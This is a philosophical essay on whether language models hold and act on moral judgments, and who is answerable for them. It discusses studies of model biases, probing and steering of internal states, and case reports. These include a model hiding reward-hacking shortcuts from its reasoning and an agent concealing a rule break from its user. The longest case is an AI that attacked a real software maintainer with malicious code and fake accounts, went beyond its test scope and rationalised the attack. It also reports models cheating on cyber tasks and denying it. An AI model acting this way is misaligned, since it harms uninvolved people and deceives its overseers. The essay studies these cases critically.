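A language model might write that a man is not worth the delay and then drive over him. It may have acted on the judgment it stated, or it may have produced a likely sentence followed by a likely action. One transcript isn't enough to tell which happened. Experimenters can get better evidence by rewording a question, altering the model's internal state, or presenting the same facts in another setting, and then checking what else changes. The experiments below weren't designed with Scanlon, Smith or Talbert in mind, but they bear on the five tests for normative judgment (content, inference, revision, guidance and ownership).

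### Verdicts that change with the wording

A woman who thinks she ought to report a colleague's fraud will answer yes to "Should I report it?" and no to "Should I keep quiet?" Most language models of 2024 were not reliably consistent in this way. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder put moral dilemmas to several leading models and to samples of 285, 474 and 491 Americans. Most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was phrased, so a change of wording could reverse their advice. The people showed no such leaning. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. A comparison of models with and without the later training that turns text predictors into chatbots suggested that this training caused the biases.

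These verdicts do badly on the content test because an answer that depends on whether "yes" or "no" means reporting the fraud isn't a view about fraud. However, people's answers also shift with the framing. Many choose a different medical programme when the same results are described as deaths instead of lives saved. We conclude only that some of their answers are poor evidence of their views about life and death, not that they have no such views.

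Researchers often give language models questionnaires written for people and treat the answers as the models' values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that minor changes in the format of the questions could alter the results considerably. They also found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement with that culture on others.

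Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found much more order in *Utility Engineering*. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted the choices with a formula in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ²(*x*), so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

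Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model that firmly preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* would fit badly, because no set of utilities allows such a cycle. As models became more capable, the fit improved and cycles became rare. Mazeika and colleagues then used the fitted utilities to work out how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded lives in one country against lives in another. The utilities ranked a life in Pakistan above one in China, and a life in China above one in the United States.

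Judging that some people's lives matter less because of where they live would clearly be an objectionable normative judgment. GPT-4o appeared to make this judgment when researchers required it to choose between options, but when Khan and colleagues allowed it to answer that the options were equal, it mostly gave that answer.

That doesn't show that the ranking was an accident of the method. Juliet, the professor whose implicit bias conflicts with her egalitarian convictions, would also choose "equal" on a questionnaire but show her bias when she had to pick between two applicants. Her bias looks like a tacit judgment because it affects many kinds of decision. To say the same of GPT-4o's ranking, we would want evidence that it also affects tasks that don't mention rankings, such as drafting an aid budget. Consistent forced choices show that the model has a stable tendency, but not whether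 that tendency amounts to a judgment.

### Finding duty and intention inside a model

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies both a model's answers and what happens between the input and the answer, which questionnaires don't show. The researchers wrote and collected stories with bad outcomes and asked how responsible each character was and how much blame each deserved, on a four-step scale from "no" to "high". In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings during an exercise, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. Two psychologists answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the 7,639 on which both gave the same answer.

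Of the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 came closest to the psychologists, matching their exact answer 58% of the time. It did somewhat better at ranking the characters in a story, with a correlation of 0.627 (1 is perfect agreement). Larger open models generally agreed with the psychologists more than smaller ones did.

These scores matter less for our question than how a model arrives at its verdict. Mr Potter would disagree with the psychologists about how much George's ruin counts against him, but he still makes normative judgments.

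For that, Yu and colleagues turned to five small open models with between one and eight billion weights. While a model processes a text, it passes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from one layer of the network to the next. The researchers tried to read five features of each character from these numbers: whether she acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. These are roughly the features that decide whether an excuse is any good. For each feature they fitted a simple formula, called a probe,

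p(feature present | *z*) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*),

in which *z* is the hidden state just before the verdict, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. They tested each probe on stories it had not learned from. Guessing would be right half the time. The probes for intention and duty approached 90% in the three larger models, while the probes for foresight were weaker.

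A model could carry this information without using it, just as a clerk can file a letter without reading it. So Yu and colleagues altered the hidden state just before the verdict,

*z*′ = *z* ± α*v*,

where *v* is the direction that the probe associates with, say, duty, after removing its overlap with the other features, and α sets how hard to push. If duty works in the model as it does in people, pushing towards it should increase the blame and pushing away should reduce it. They compared the results with those of a push in a random direction, and with those of a direction learned from scrambled labels. For intention and duty, the verdicts shifted as predicted in all five models, for responsibility and for blame, when the push came 60% or 80% of the way through the network. Across all five features, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, feature and question passed at 60% depth, but only six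 did at 20%. The ability to prevent the outcome had the fewest effects.

This is fairly good evidence on the inference test. Something in these models represents a character as having had a duty, and it contributes to the verdict on her as a premise contributes to a conclusion. It is harder to say whether that verdict is a normative judgment, because a model that only predicted how psychologists would answer would need the same representations and would have to combine them in the same way.

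The verdicts also concern other people's conduct, and a model can blame a platoon leader without its view of duty affecting its own actions. Yu and colleagues changed a one-word answer about a character in a story. Much stronger evidence would come from an experiment that located a model's sense of its own duty, altered it in the middle of a task and changed what the model did next, particularly with one of the large models now working as agents.

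### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A model's written reasoning seems to be more direct evidence of what it took to be a reason, but Google has shown that training can easily spoil this evidence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as getting code to pass its tests when it doesn't do what it should.

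The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released.

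If a teacher punishes a boy for talking about cheating but seldom catches him cheating, the boy may learn to stop talking about it. His silence wouldn't show that he had stopped treating good marks as a reason to cheat. The same is true of the model, so a model's written reasoning can't be a complete list of what it takes to be reasons. Smith's view doesn't require such a list, because she holds people answerable for judgments they haven't put into words, even to themselves.

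Still, at the end of the run the model was mentioning almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, despite direct pressure not to. Written reasoning seems to be useful evidence when training hasn't targeted it, and it can reveal things that a model's answer to the user conceals. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built on the earlier Google model Gemini 3, that got an unexpected result from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent recognised a clear rule and a way to obey it, but it broke the rule and considered how to keep this from the user. The example comes from one agent, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

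Google's figures concern reasons that a model leaves out, so they don't show whether the reasons it writes down affect what it does. Testing that requires changing the considerations given to the model and observing how it acts.

### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was testing how well models could break into computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it runs these tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to learn what the models are capable of. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real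 people and organisations.

In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically writes a summary and continues from it. They took such a summary from just before the attack and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

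Starting from each summary, the researchers let the model resume its task, with a simulator in place of the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, from the same summary, they asked the model directly whether continuing the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. Each model resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

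Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it answered, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they answered that it would harm real people. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and conduct. The wording of the question evidently still affects the results, so conclusions about the other three models should be cautious.

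### What Mythos 5 took to be true

On the judgment-based account, ignorance of the facts can excuse someone, as it does Levy's rose-picker. During the original attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a "persona" and wrote as if the test's designers had invented the character. If it took the maintainer to be fictional, its attack may have expressed no view about any real person.

The way the model reached its conclusion weakens this excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 justifications from the models' answers that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 gave these more often than any other model they examined. For example, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such files. About a third included the argument that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the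 maintainer was part of the exercise. Some even cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial.

All the invalid justifications favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes would probably have gone the other way. Weaker Anthropic models gave fewer invalid justifications, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain the pattern either. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect. Anthropic found similar problems when it examined a separate set of incidents in September 2026, listing "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" among those that recurred.

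People do this too. A man who badly wants to drive home may persuade himself that three glasses of wine don't count because he had dinner. We don't excuse him the way we excuse the rose-picker, because he had good evidence that he was unfit to drive. Smith excuses the rose-picker only because reasonable people have no grounds to think that plants suffer. Mythos 5 had grounds to think that the maintainer was real, and in the replays it had up to 16 more. If it makes judgments at all, its mistake about the maintainer looks more like the driver's than the rose-picker's.

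A model that gave real people no weight would have no need to argue that the maintainer was simulated. Similarly, the driver reasons about his dinner only because he thinks drunk driving is wrong. So the rationalisations could be a sign that Mythos 5 treated harm to real people as a reason against attacking. They could also be a habit of style, if training rewarded reasoning that sounds responsible. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

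### Weakness of will, insincerity or no judgment

Setting aside the simulated persona, how should we interpret runs where the model attacks even though, when asked separately, it answers that the attack would harm a real person and is out of scope?

Mythos 5 might be weak-willed, like Scanlon's patient who firmly believes he must call the doctor but doesn't. On this explanation, the model judged that it ought to stop, but a strong tendency to complete tasks overwhelmed that judgment. Its answers and its conduct would then both be genuine. Smith would hold the model answerable for both, as she does the man who fears spiders but denies that they are dangerous.

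But weakness of will requires the agent to hold the better judgment when it acts, and there is little evidence that Mythos 5 did. The answer and the attack came from separate continuations of the same summary, so nothing shows that the model held that verdict during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. The further it got, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. That resembles a dieter who decides, with the cake in front of her, that one slice can't matter. Changing a judgment to suit one's conduct is a different failing from acting against a judgment one still holds.

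A second explanation, which there is some reason to take seriously, is that the answers were insincere. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Those lies concealed misconduct, whereas the answers in the replays condemned what the model was about to do. A model that meant to go on deceiving people would be unlikely to tell an investigator that the victim was real and the act was wrong. It would say that it was all a game, which is closer to what Mythos 5 wrote when it had fewer clarifications.

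The model might still be giving whatever answer a questioner would approve of, without holding any view. This kind of insincerity is hard to distinguish from the third explanation, that there is no judgment at all. Training might have given the model two unconnected habits, answering questions about harm as a careful person would and persisting with difficult tasks. More clarifications would then change the model's answers but not its conduct, which is what happened with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues make the related suggestion that what the model learned about good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

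I think the disconnected habits explain the replays of Mythos 5 better than weakness of will or deliberate insincerity does, but they don't explain everything. The model usually stopped when the summary told it not to attack, so it could use what the summary contained. And in some runs a model abandoned a plan against one target after considering the harm, then attacked the maintainer. Considerations about harm can therefore affect what some models decide to do, at least some of the time.

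The model may also have been consistent, since "This would harm a real person" is a statement of fact rather than a moral judgment. Talbert's psychopath would agree that his blow will hurt the shopkeeper, and might agree that robbery is illegal, but he hits her because he gives her pain no weight. Mythos 5 might likewise have known that the maintainer was real without taking this as a reason to stop. Sixteen clarifications about the maintainer never stopped it, whereas a direct prohibition usually did, which is what we would expect of an agent that treats instructions as reasons but gives strangers' interests no weight.

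This disregard is the only available explanation that meets all of Talbert's conditions for blame, so it deserves some suspicion. The prohibition came in addition to all 16 clarifications and made explicit what the model would otherwise have had to infer. Perhaps Mythos 5 stopped because it no longer had to infer anything. We could test these explanations by giving it the prohibition without the clarifications, or by telling it that the maintainer was real and would welcome the attack. If it gave the maintainer's interests no weight, the maintainer's consent should make no difference.

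An even better test would combine this experiment with the method of Yu and colleagues. If researchers could read from Mythos 5's hidden states whether it represented the maintainer as real during the attack, they could distinguish ignorance from disregard without relying on what it wrote. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on written reasoning and answers, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either.

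### Holding back for different reasons

Because a single incident might have been a chance event, AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models through them two to five times each. In each challenge, the model had already failed to get into its permitted target. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and which reasons it wrote down when it didn't.

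| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
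| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows illustrate what Scanlon means by the meaning of an action. In these challenges neither model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, though GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, and in the replays it had often continued one. Going by what they wrote, Opus 5.5 held back mainly because an attack would have been harmful or outside the task, and GPT-5.5 mainly because of practical obstacles. Their reasons differed, like those of the two nephews who visit their aunt. A judgment-based account would give only Opus 5.5 credit for its restraint. A model that holds back because of obstacles may also stop holding back when someone removes them. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the reasons were often mixed and hard to classify.

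Opus 5.5 may not deserve credit for its restraint either. The newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour. If they held back because they were probably being watched, their restraint would resemble that of a psychopath who spares the shopkeeper because her screams would bring the neighbours. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this. It is less of a concern for Mythos 5, which mentioned a possible test in only 2% of its runs.

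GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty because it correctly stated, in 89% of its simulated runs, that its tools were returning fabricated results. We can therefore infer little from its 32% about how it regards strangers, since it may have thought that no strangers were involved. It still exceeded its instructions, so it may be open to criticism for that.

### Teaching a model why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) suggests that improving a model's answers about harm sometimes improves its conduct, which shouldn't happen if the two come from disconnected habits. Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to advise people on ethical dilemmas. In the training examples, the person asking faced the dilemma, and the model had no decision of its own to make. The training still reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on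 a test made up of fictional dilemmas.

This matters because a model could give excellent advice and never follow it. Here, changing the model's advice also changed its conduct. The simplest explanation is that both came from something the model had learned about reasons, rather than from two separate habits.

Results from another kind of training support this explanation. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test but not in separate audits of their behaviour. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped in situations that differed from the training.

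Good conduct on a test of fictional dilemmas may not carry over to long hacking tasks like the one on which Mythos 5 went wrong. The same model could quite possibly have a coherent outlook when it discusses dilemmas and makes brief choices, but lose that coherence hours into a difficult task. People also lose it when they are absorbed in something, though seldom after they have been reminded 16 times.

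### How the models do on each test

There is moderately good evidence that language models pass the content test. Duty and intention affect the verdicts of small models in roughly the way they should, and when Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 held back, they mostly cited harm or scope. However, some verdicts still depend on how a question is worded. The evidence also fits a model that represents what people would consider a reason but never itself takes anything to be a reason. Nobody has yet run an experiment that clearly distinguishes such a model from one that does take things to be reasons.

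Whether a model draws an inference depends heavily on the setting. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly, it could work out from the clarifications that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. During the attack, it either did not draw that conclusion or drew it without changing what it did. This failure is odd because the model has the ability but doesn't use it where it matters most. Juliet has the same trouble when she grades papers, but few people's reasoning differs so sharply between settings.

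Shanahan's doubt about whether a bare model can update its beliefs seems too general, since Mythos 5 did change its answers as the clarifications accumulated. It resisted revisions that would have kept it from completing the task. People can be just as stubborn about judgments they benefit from, and we still call those judgments. But if evidence changed only the model's answers and never its conduct, it would be hard to say that the state behind the conduct had responded to reasons.

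The models differ most in whether their moral judgments guide their actions. Under the conditions of the replay, Mythos 5's verdict that the attack was harmful did not guide what it did, so the attack did not express that verdict. Blaming the model therefore requires attributing some other judgment to it, most plausibly that the maintainer's interests didn't count. The experiments leave this possible but don't establish it. Opus 5.5 provides the best evidence of a model whose stated reasons fit its restraint, but that evidence is weaker than the figures alone suggest because the model suspected it was being tested. The advice-trained versions of Claude are the clearest case in which a change in what a model had learned about other people's reasons carried over to its own choices.

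In these experiments, a probe can locate a state in the network and a replay can connect it to an action, but neither method can establish whether the state is the model's own or belongs to a role the model is playing.

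## Whose judgments they would be

Smith excuses the hypnotised man for thinking ill of his best friend because the thought isn't really his. A language model gets nearly everything it has from training that people designed. Even if it gives a stranger's interests no weight and acts accordingly, the disregard might belong to those people. It is also unclear what "it" refers to, since one network can run many conversations at once and present very different characters in them.

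### Engineered values

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that a robot could have every capacity moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because of how it came to have its values. An earlier version of the argument, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Ann's values to Beth and remove any of her own that compete with them. Beth now loves her long days and, on reflection, approves of them as fully as Ann does. Mele thinks Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, though their minds no longer differ in any relevant way.

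The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a new robot has none to override. But Mele imagines a devil who creates a person with values already built in. If she can't get rid of them, Mele counts them as compelled, even though the devil overrode nothing. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this person. A robot that learns from experience may surprise its designers, but it needs some goal, such as a reward to maximise, before it has any motive to learn. The designers supply that goal, and the robot cannot give it up.

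People also owe their characters to genes and upbringing, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed, he has a crisis, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine this happening to a robot.

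Altehenger and colleagues reply that they claim only that disapproval of a machine can be fitting, while philosophers who worry about manipulation are mostly asking whether someone deserves to suffer for what he did. Travis, their human taxi driver, may have become ruthless because of a bad childhood or interference by neuroscientists. This might make it unfair to punish him, but they argue that he is still ruthless, and that ruthlessness merits disapproval wherever it came from. They add in a footnote that people also start life with desires they didn't choose and acquire others by learning. This is a good answer to the point about the robot's first goal, since a baby can't give up wanting food and comfort either.

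Smith and Talbert recognize only one kind of moral responsibility, so they can't limit their claim to disapproval in this way. Scanlon and Smith blame Robert Harris despite his brutal upbringing, but they excuse people for what hypnosis or a brain implant makes them think. Miller, in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, quotes Scanlon's explanation that such influences cut the link between what someone does and his judgments. Harris's upbringing left that link intact.

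### A good man with new values

Miller describes a case of manipulation in which a man's attitudes stay linked to his judgments. Jason has devoted his life to charity. One night, neuroscientists implant in him the judgment that the world would be better without weak people, together with values that fit it. They erase any values that conflict with it but leave his memories intact. He wakes up surprised that he no longer cares about people in need, and supposes he has finally seen the truth about them. For a year, nothing he could experience, do or think would change his mind.

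Jason's hostility reflects his judgments and coheres with the rest of his outlook. It also meets Smith's requirement that an attitude be open to revision in principle. If Jason took something to be a sufficient reason to give up his new judgment, he would give it up, but he is now unable to see anything as such a reason. Smith's account therefore implies that he is blameworthy the next morning, which Miller finds hard to believe. Miller also does not think time alone could make him blameworthy. If the effect lasted fifteen years, the new values would long since have become part of Jason's life, but he would never have had a chance to reject them.

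Miller proposes that someone is not blameworthy for a value if she acquired it in a way that completely bypassed her rational capacities and has been unable to shed it at any time since. The second condition matters because a person who could have rejected an implanted value, but kept it, may have made it her own. The first matters because some people can't shed values they acquired in the ordinary way. Miller's example is Kate, who is so convinced that we should help people in need that no amount of reflection would change her mind, and this is to her credit. On this proposal, Jason is a bad man but not blameworthy, a distinction that Levy wanted and Smith resisted.

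Harry Frankfurt would have blamed Jason. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or somebody's plan. Michael McKenna, who is undecided, suggests that this view sounds harsher than it is because we may hesitate to blame Jason when the neuroscientists wronged him so badly, but we can admit that they did and still blame him. We can also say of Jason, as Smith does of Harris, that he is responsible for having his values but not for acquiring them.

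Much of our sympathy for Jason is probably for the good man he was the day before. To find out whether engineered values are an excuse by themselves, we need a case in which no person existed before the values were engineered. Mele's devil case is one, and the training of a language model is another.

### Training and upbringing

The first stage of training can't bypass a model's rational capacities, because the model doesn't have any yet. Infants also pick up their first habits and attachments before they can reason. The later stages are more troubling, because by the time a developer works on a model's character, the model can already continue an argument and draw conclusions. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Claude's Character* (Willison, 2024), the company began this "character training" with Claude 3 to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Even if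 the training texts contain good arguments for these traits, training adjusts the weights whether or not the model would have accepted those arguments, whereas a child can listen to a lecture from her father and decide that he is wrong.

However, training does more than reinforce particular responses. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a training example shifts a model toward the sort of character who would respond that way. Training a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, but this doesn't happen if the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in the school play. Models can also pick up character from stories, as children do. *Story Imprinting* (2026)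 reports that after training on third-person stories, assistants absorbed traits from human characters they resembled, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about what the assistant was like.

A model that turns malicious after being trained to write bad code has learned which traits go together, and nobody has persuaded it with a reason to be malicious. But people acquire many of their attitudes in much the same way, by imitation and association, and Smith still holds them answerable for those attitudes.

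Developers can also give different models similar characters, a kind of control that few parents have over unrelated children. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained different models on the same written description of a loving character. Afterwards, the models ranked traits in very similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports Hakli and Mäkelä, because it suggests that the outcome depended more on the developer's choice than on anything in the models themselves. But this control has limits. Anthropic admits in *persona selection model*, its announcement of the work by Marks and colleagues, that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Much of an assistant's character comes from text that millions of people wrote without intending to shape an AI.

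Miller's second condition is harder to apply. In one sense, a model with fixed weights can't give up any of its values, because reflecting on them can't permanently change them. Within a conversation, though, a good objection may lead it to drop a judgment and act differently. If the model dismissed such an objection, it is less like Jason than like an ordinary person who ignored good advice. It would have the strongest claim to Jason's excuse if no argument in any conversation could change its judgment. But such a judgment would also do badly on the revision test, so Miller's condition may exempt few systems that had otherwise passed all five tests.

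### One network and two sets of instructions

Two companies might use the same trained network to book meeting rooms. The first instructs its assistant to treat every team's reservation as a commitment. The second instructs its assistant to put its own team first and let other teams look after themselves. In both offices, another team has reserved the only suitable room. The first assistant writes that the other team is counting on the room and suggests meeting tomorrow. The second cancels the reservation and, when the other team complains, argues that anyone with an important meeting would have booked a second room as well. The two assistants have the same weights, but they have defended and acted on opposite judgments.

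If the network is the judge, it judges both that a reservation is a reason to leave the room alone and that it isn't. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the network as a candidate partly because its behaviour varies so wildly. He adds that a network is an abstract function, which doesn't change as a conversation goes on. We might credit the network with one general judgment, that its instructions decide what counts as a reason. That judgment would be as objectionable as a soldier's readiness to obey any order, but we couldn't attribute it to a network that refuses some instructions.

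A particular piece of hardware is a worse candidate. One reply in a conversation may come from a data centre in New York and the next from one in Texas, and a single chip may work on several conversations at once.

A more promising candidate is one run of the network, which is the network processing a single conversation, on whatever hardware. There are then two agents in the example, each with a consistent view. Jonathan Birch objects that nothing lasting is there to hold a view, because each step is a separate computation and only the transcript connects them. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the steps share much more than a transcript, because the network stores numbers as it processes each word or piece of a word, and later steps use them. In one open model, Llama 3 70B, the step after the first hundred pieces draws on 64,000 of these connections. They can carry something like an intention.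 When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and steered the line towards that word. Without such connections, it would be hard to say that a model cancelled a reservation because of something it had concluded several sentences earlier.

If a company switches to a different network halfway through a conversation, that conversation spans two runs. The new network can read the transcript, but it has to build its own internal states and may form different plans. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds. In an abstract in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that we talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the conversation's memory, so he can count one. When it comes to blame, the second network seems more like a new employee who finds a colleague's unsent letter.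 If she sends it, she is answerable for doing so, but she may not share the contempt her colleague expressed in it.

We could also treat the network together with its instructions as the agent. This fits the example well, but the second company would then have written part of the agent it uses. Cases that the instructions don't cover might show whether the disregard belongs to the assistant or only to the company. Suppose the other team is meeting a bereaved family. If the assistant doesn't cancel their room, it was treating the instructions as an order with limits. If it cancels anyway, and is just as dismissive of visitors and cleaners whom the instructions never mentioned, the disregard looks more like its own.

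### Characters and the parts they play

The last candidate is the character that the network presents. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as role-playing, an idea that the writer Janus had developed the year before under the name "simulators". On this view, a network can play a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist as the context requires. Shanahan has since described models as playing a distribution of characters at once. An assistant that writes "their plans are not important" may then be no more contemptuous than an actor playing Mr Potter.

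But the actor doesn't really keep anyone's $8,000. If he did, we would look for the reason in his own judgments, not in Potter's. The second assistant cancels a real reservation, so we need to know whether anyone with judgments of their own is playing the part.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that no separate mind is playing the part of a chatbot's character, and that this counts in favour of the character having a mind. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and a long-winded bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from what she wants, but he can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going. The two players' minds explain everything that four minds would, so the queen has no mind of her own. A chatbot's character has no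 player like Roberta behind it, because the network has no coherent psychology apart from the characters. Keeling and Street also deny that the user is just imagining the character's mind, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines the feelings of his volleyball. Two users can separately predict whether the character will refuse a request, and both can check their predictions against its answer.

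This argument depends on an interpretationist view of the mind like Dennett's. List and Gudmunsen would want to know more about what goes on inside the system. Keeling and Street also locate the character in the exchange between user and network, so the user would help create whatever we blame.

Marks and colleagues think that a network learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, Claude is such a character, and the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have "plays a role in constituting Claude". They leave open whether the network also has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. If it does, the reasons Claude gives are a performance, and any judgments are the network's. If the network is only a kind of engine that runs the character,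 Claude is the only candidate for making those judgments.

Some roles are clearly performances. In experiments that Beckmann and Butlin describe, an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the character did not. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that Llama would readily describe itself as a researcher or an engineer when told to be one, but usually seemed aware that it was playing a role when asked directly. When the researchers shifted its internal state away from the Assistant, it could deny being a language model.

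A deeper change of character can also affect how a network evaluates things. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the hidden states of the open model Gemma-3-27B that tracked how favourably the model evaluated a task. Harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones under the ordinary assistant persona, but higher under an "evil" persona. Pushing the hidden states along this direction changed which tasks the model chose, and under the evil persona it made the model more evil. So the network has a mechanism for valuing things, but what it values depends on the character it presents.

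For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a mind might be only the part of a run in which one stable persona is active, or the mechanisms that produce that persona wherever it appears. The second option would let us blame Claude in one conversation for what Claude did in another, but it would also bring back the contradiction in the meeting-room example if both assistants are the same persona. The first option avoids this, but it implies that a new mind begins when a conversation pushes an assistant into the evil persona, even though the new persona keeps all the stored states of the old one. Phineas Gage also kept his memories after his injury, and we usually say that one man survived and changed.

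Judgment-based accounts may not need to settle how long such a mind lasts. On these accounts, blameworthiness depends on what an act expresses, so it mainly requires something that held the judgment when it acted. A single run qualifies if it keeps the same outlook from the judgment to the act and isn't playing a role while holding a different outlook. It is much less clear who would be left to blame after the conversation ends.

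### Makers and users

If a user tells an assistant to cancel another team's reservation because their plans don't matter, the judgment is the user's. If the assistant just carries out the order, the cancellation may express only the user's disregard and the assistant's willingness to help. This is also why a request for insecure code makes such a difference in training. A programmer who writes insecure code for a security class is being helpful, but one who slips it into a customer's software is not. An order doesn't always excuse the person who obeys it, though. A locksmith who knowingly lets a jealous man into his ex-wife's flat has also given her safety too little weight.

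The judgment is better ascribed to the developer when the system merely applies a priority that the developer chose and that the system can't assess, as with the ratio that Philadelphia's probation officials set. Developers can also be blameworthy for judgments they never meant to produce. Suppose a company rewards its model for finishing tasks, sees in testing that the model sacrifices strangers' interests to finish them, and releases it anyway because a delay would be expensive. The company has then decided how much those strangers matter, whether or not the model has too.

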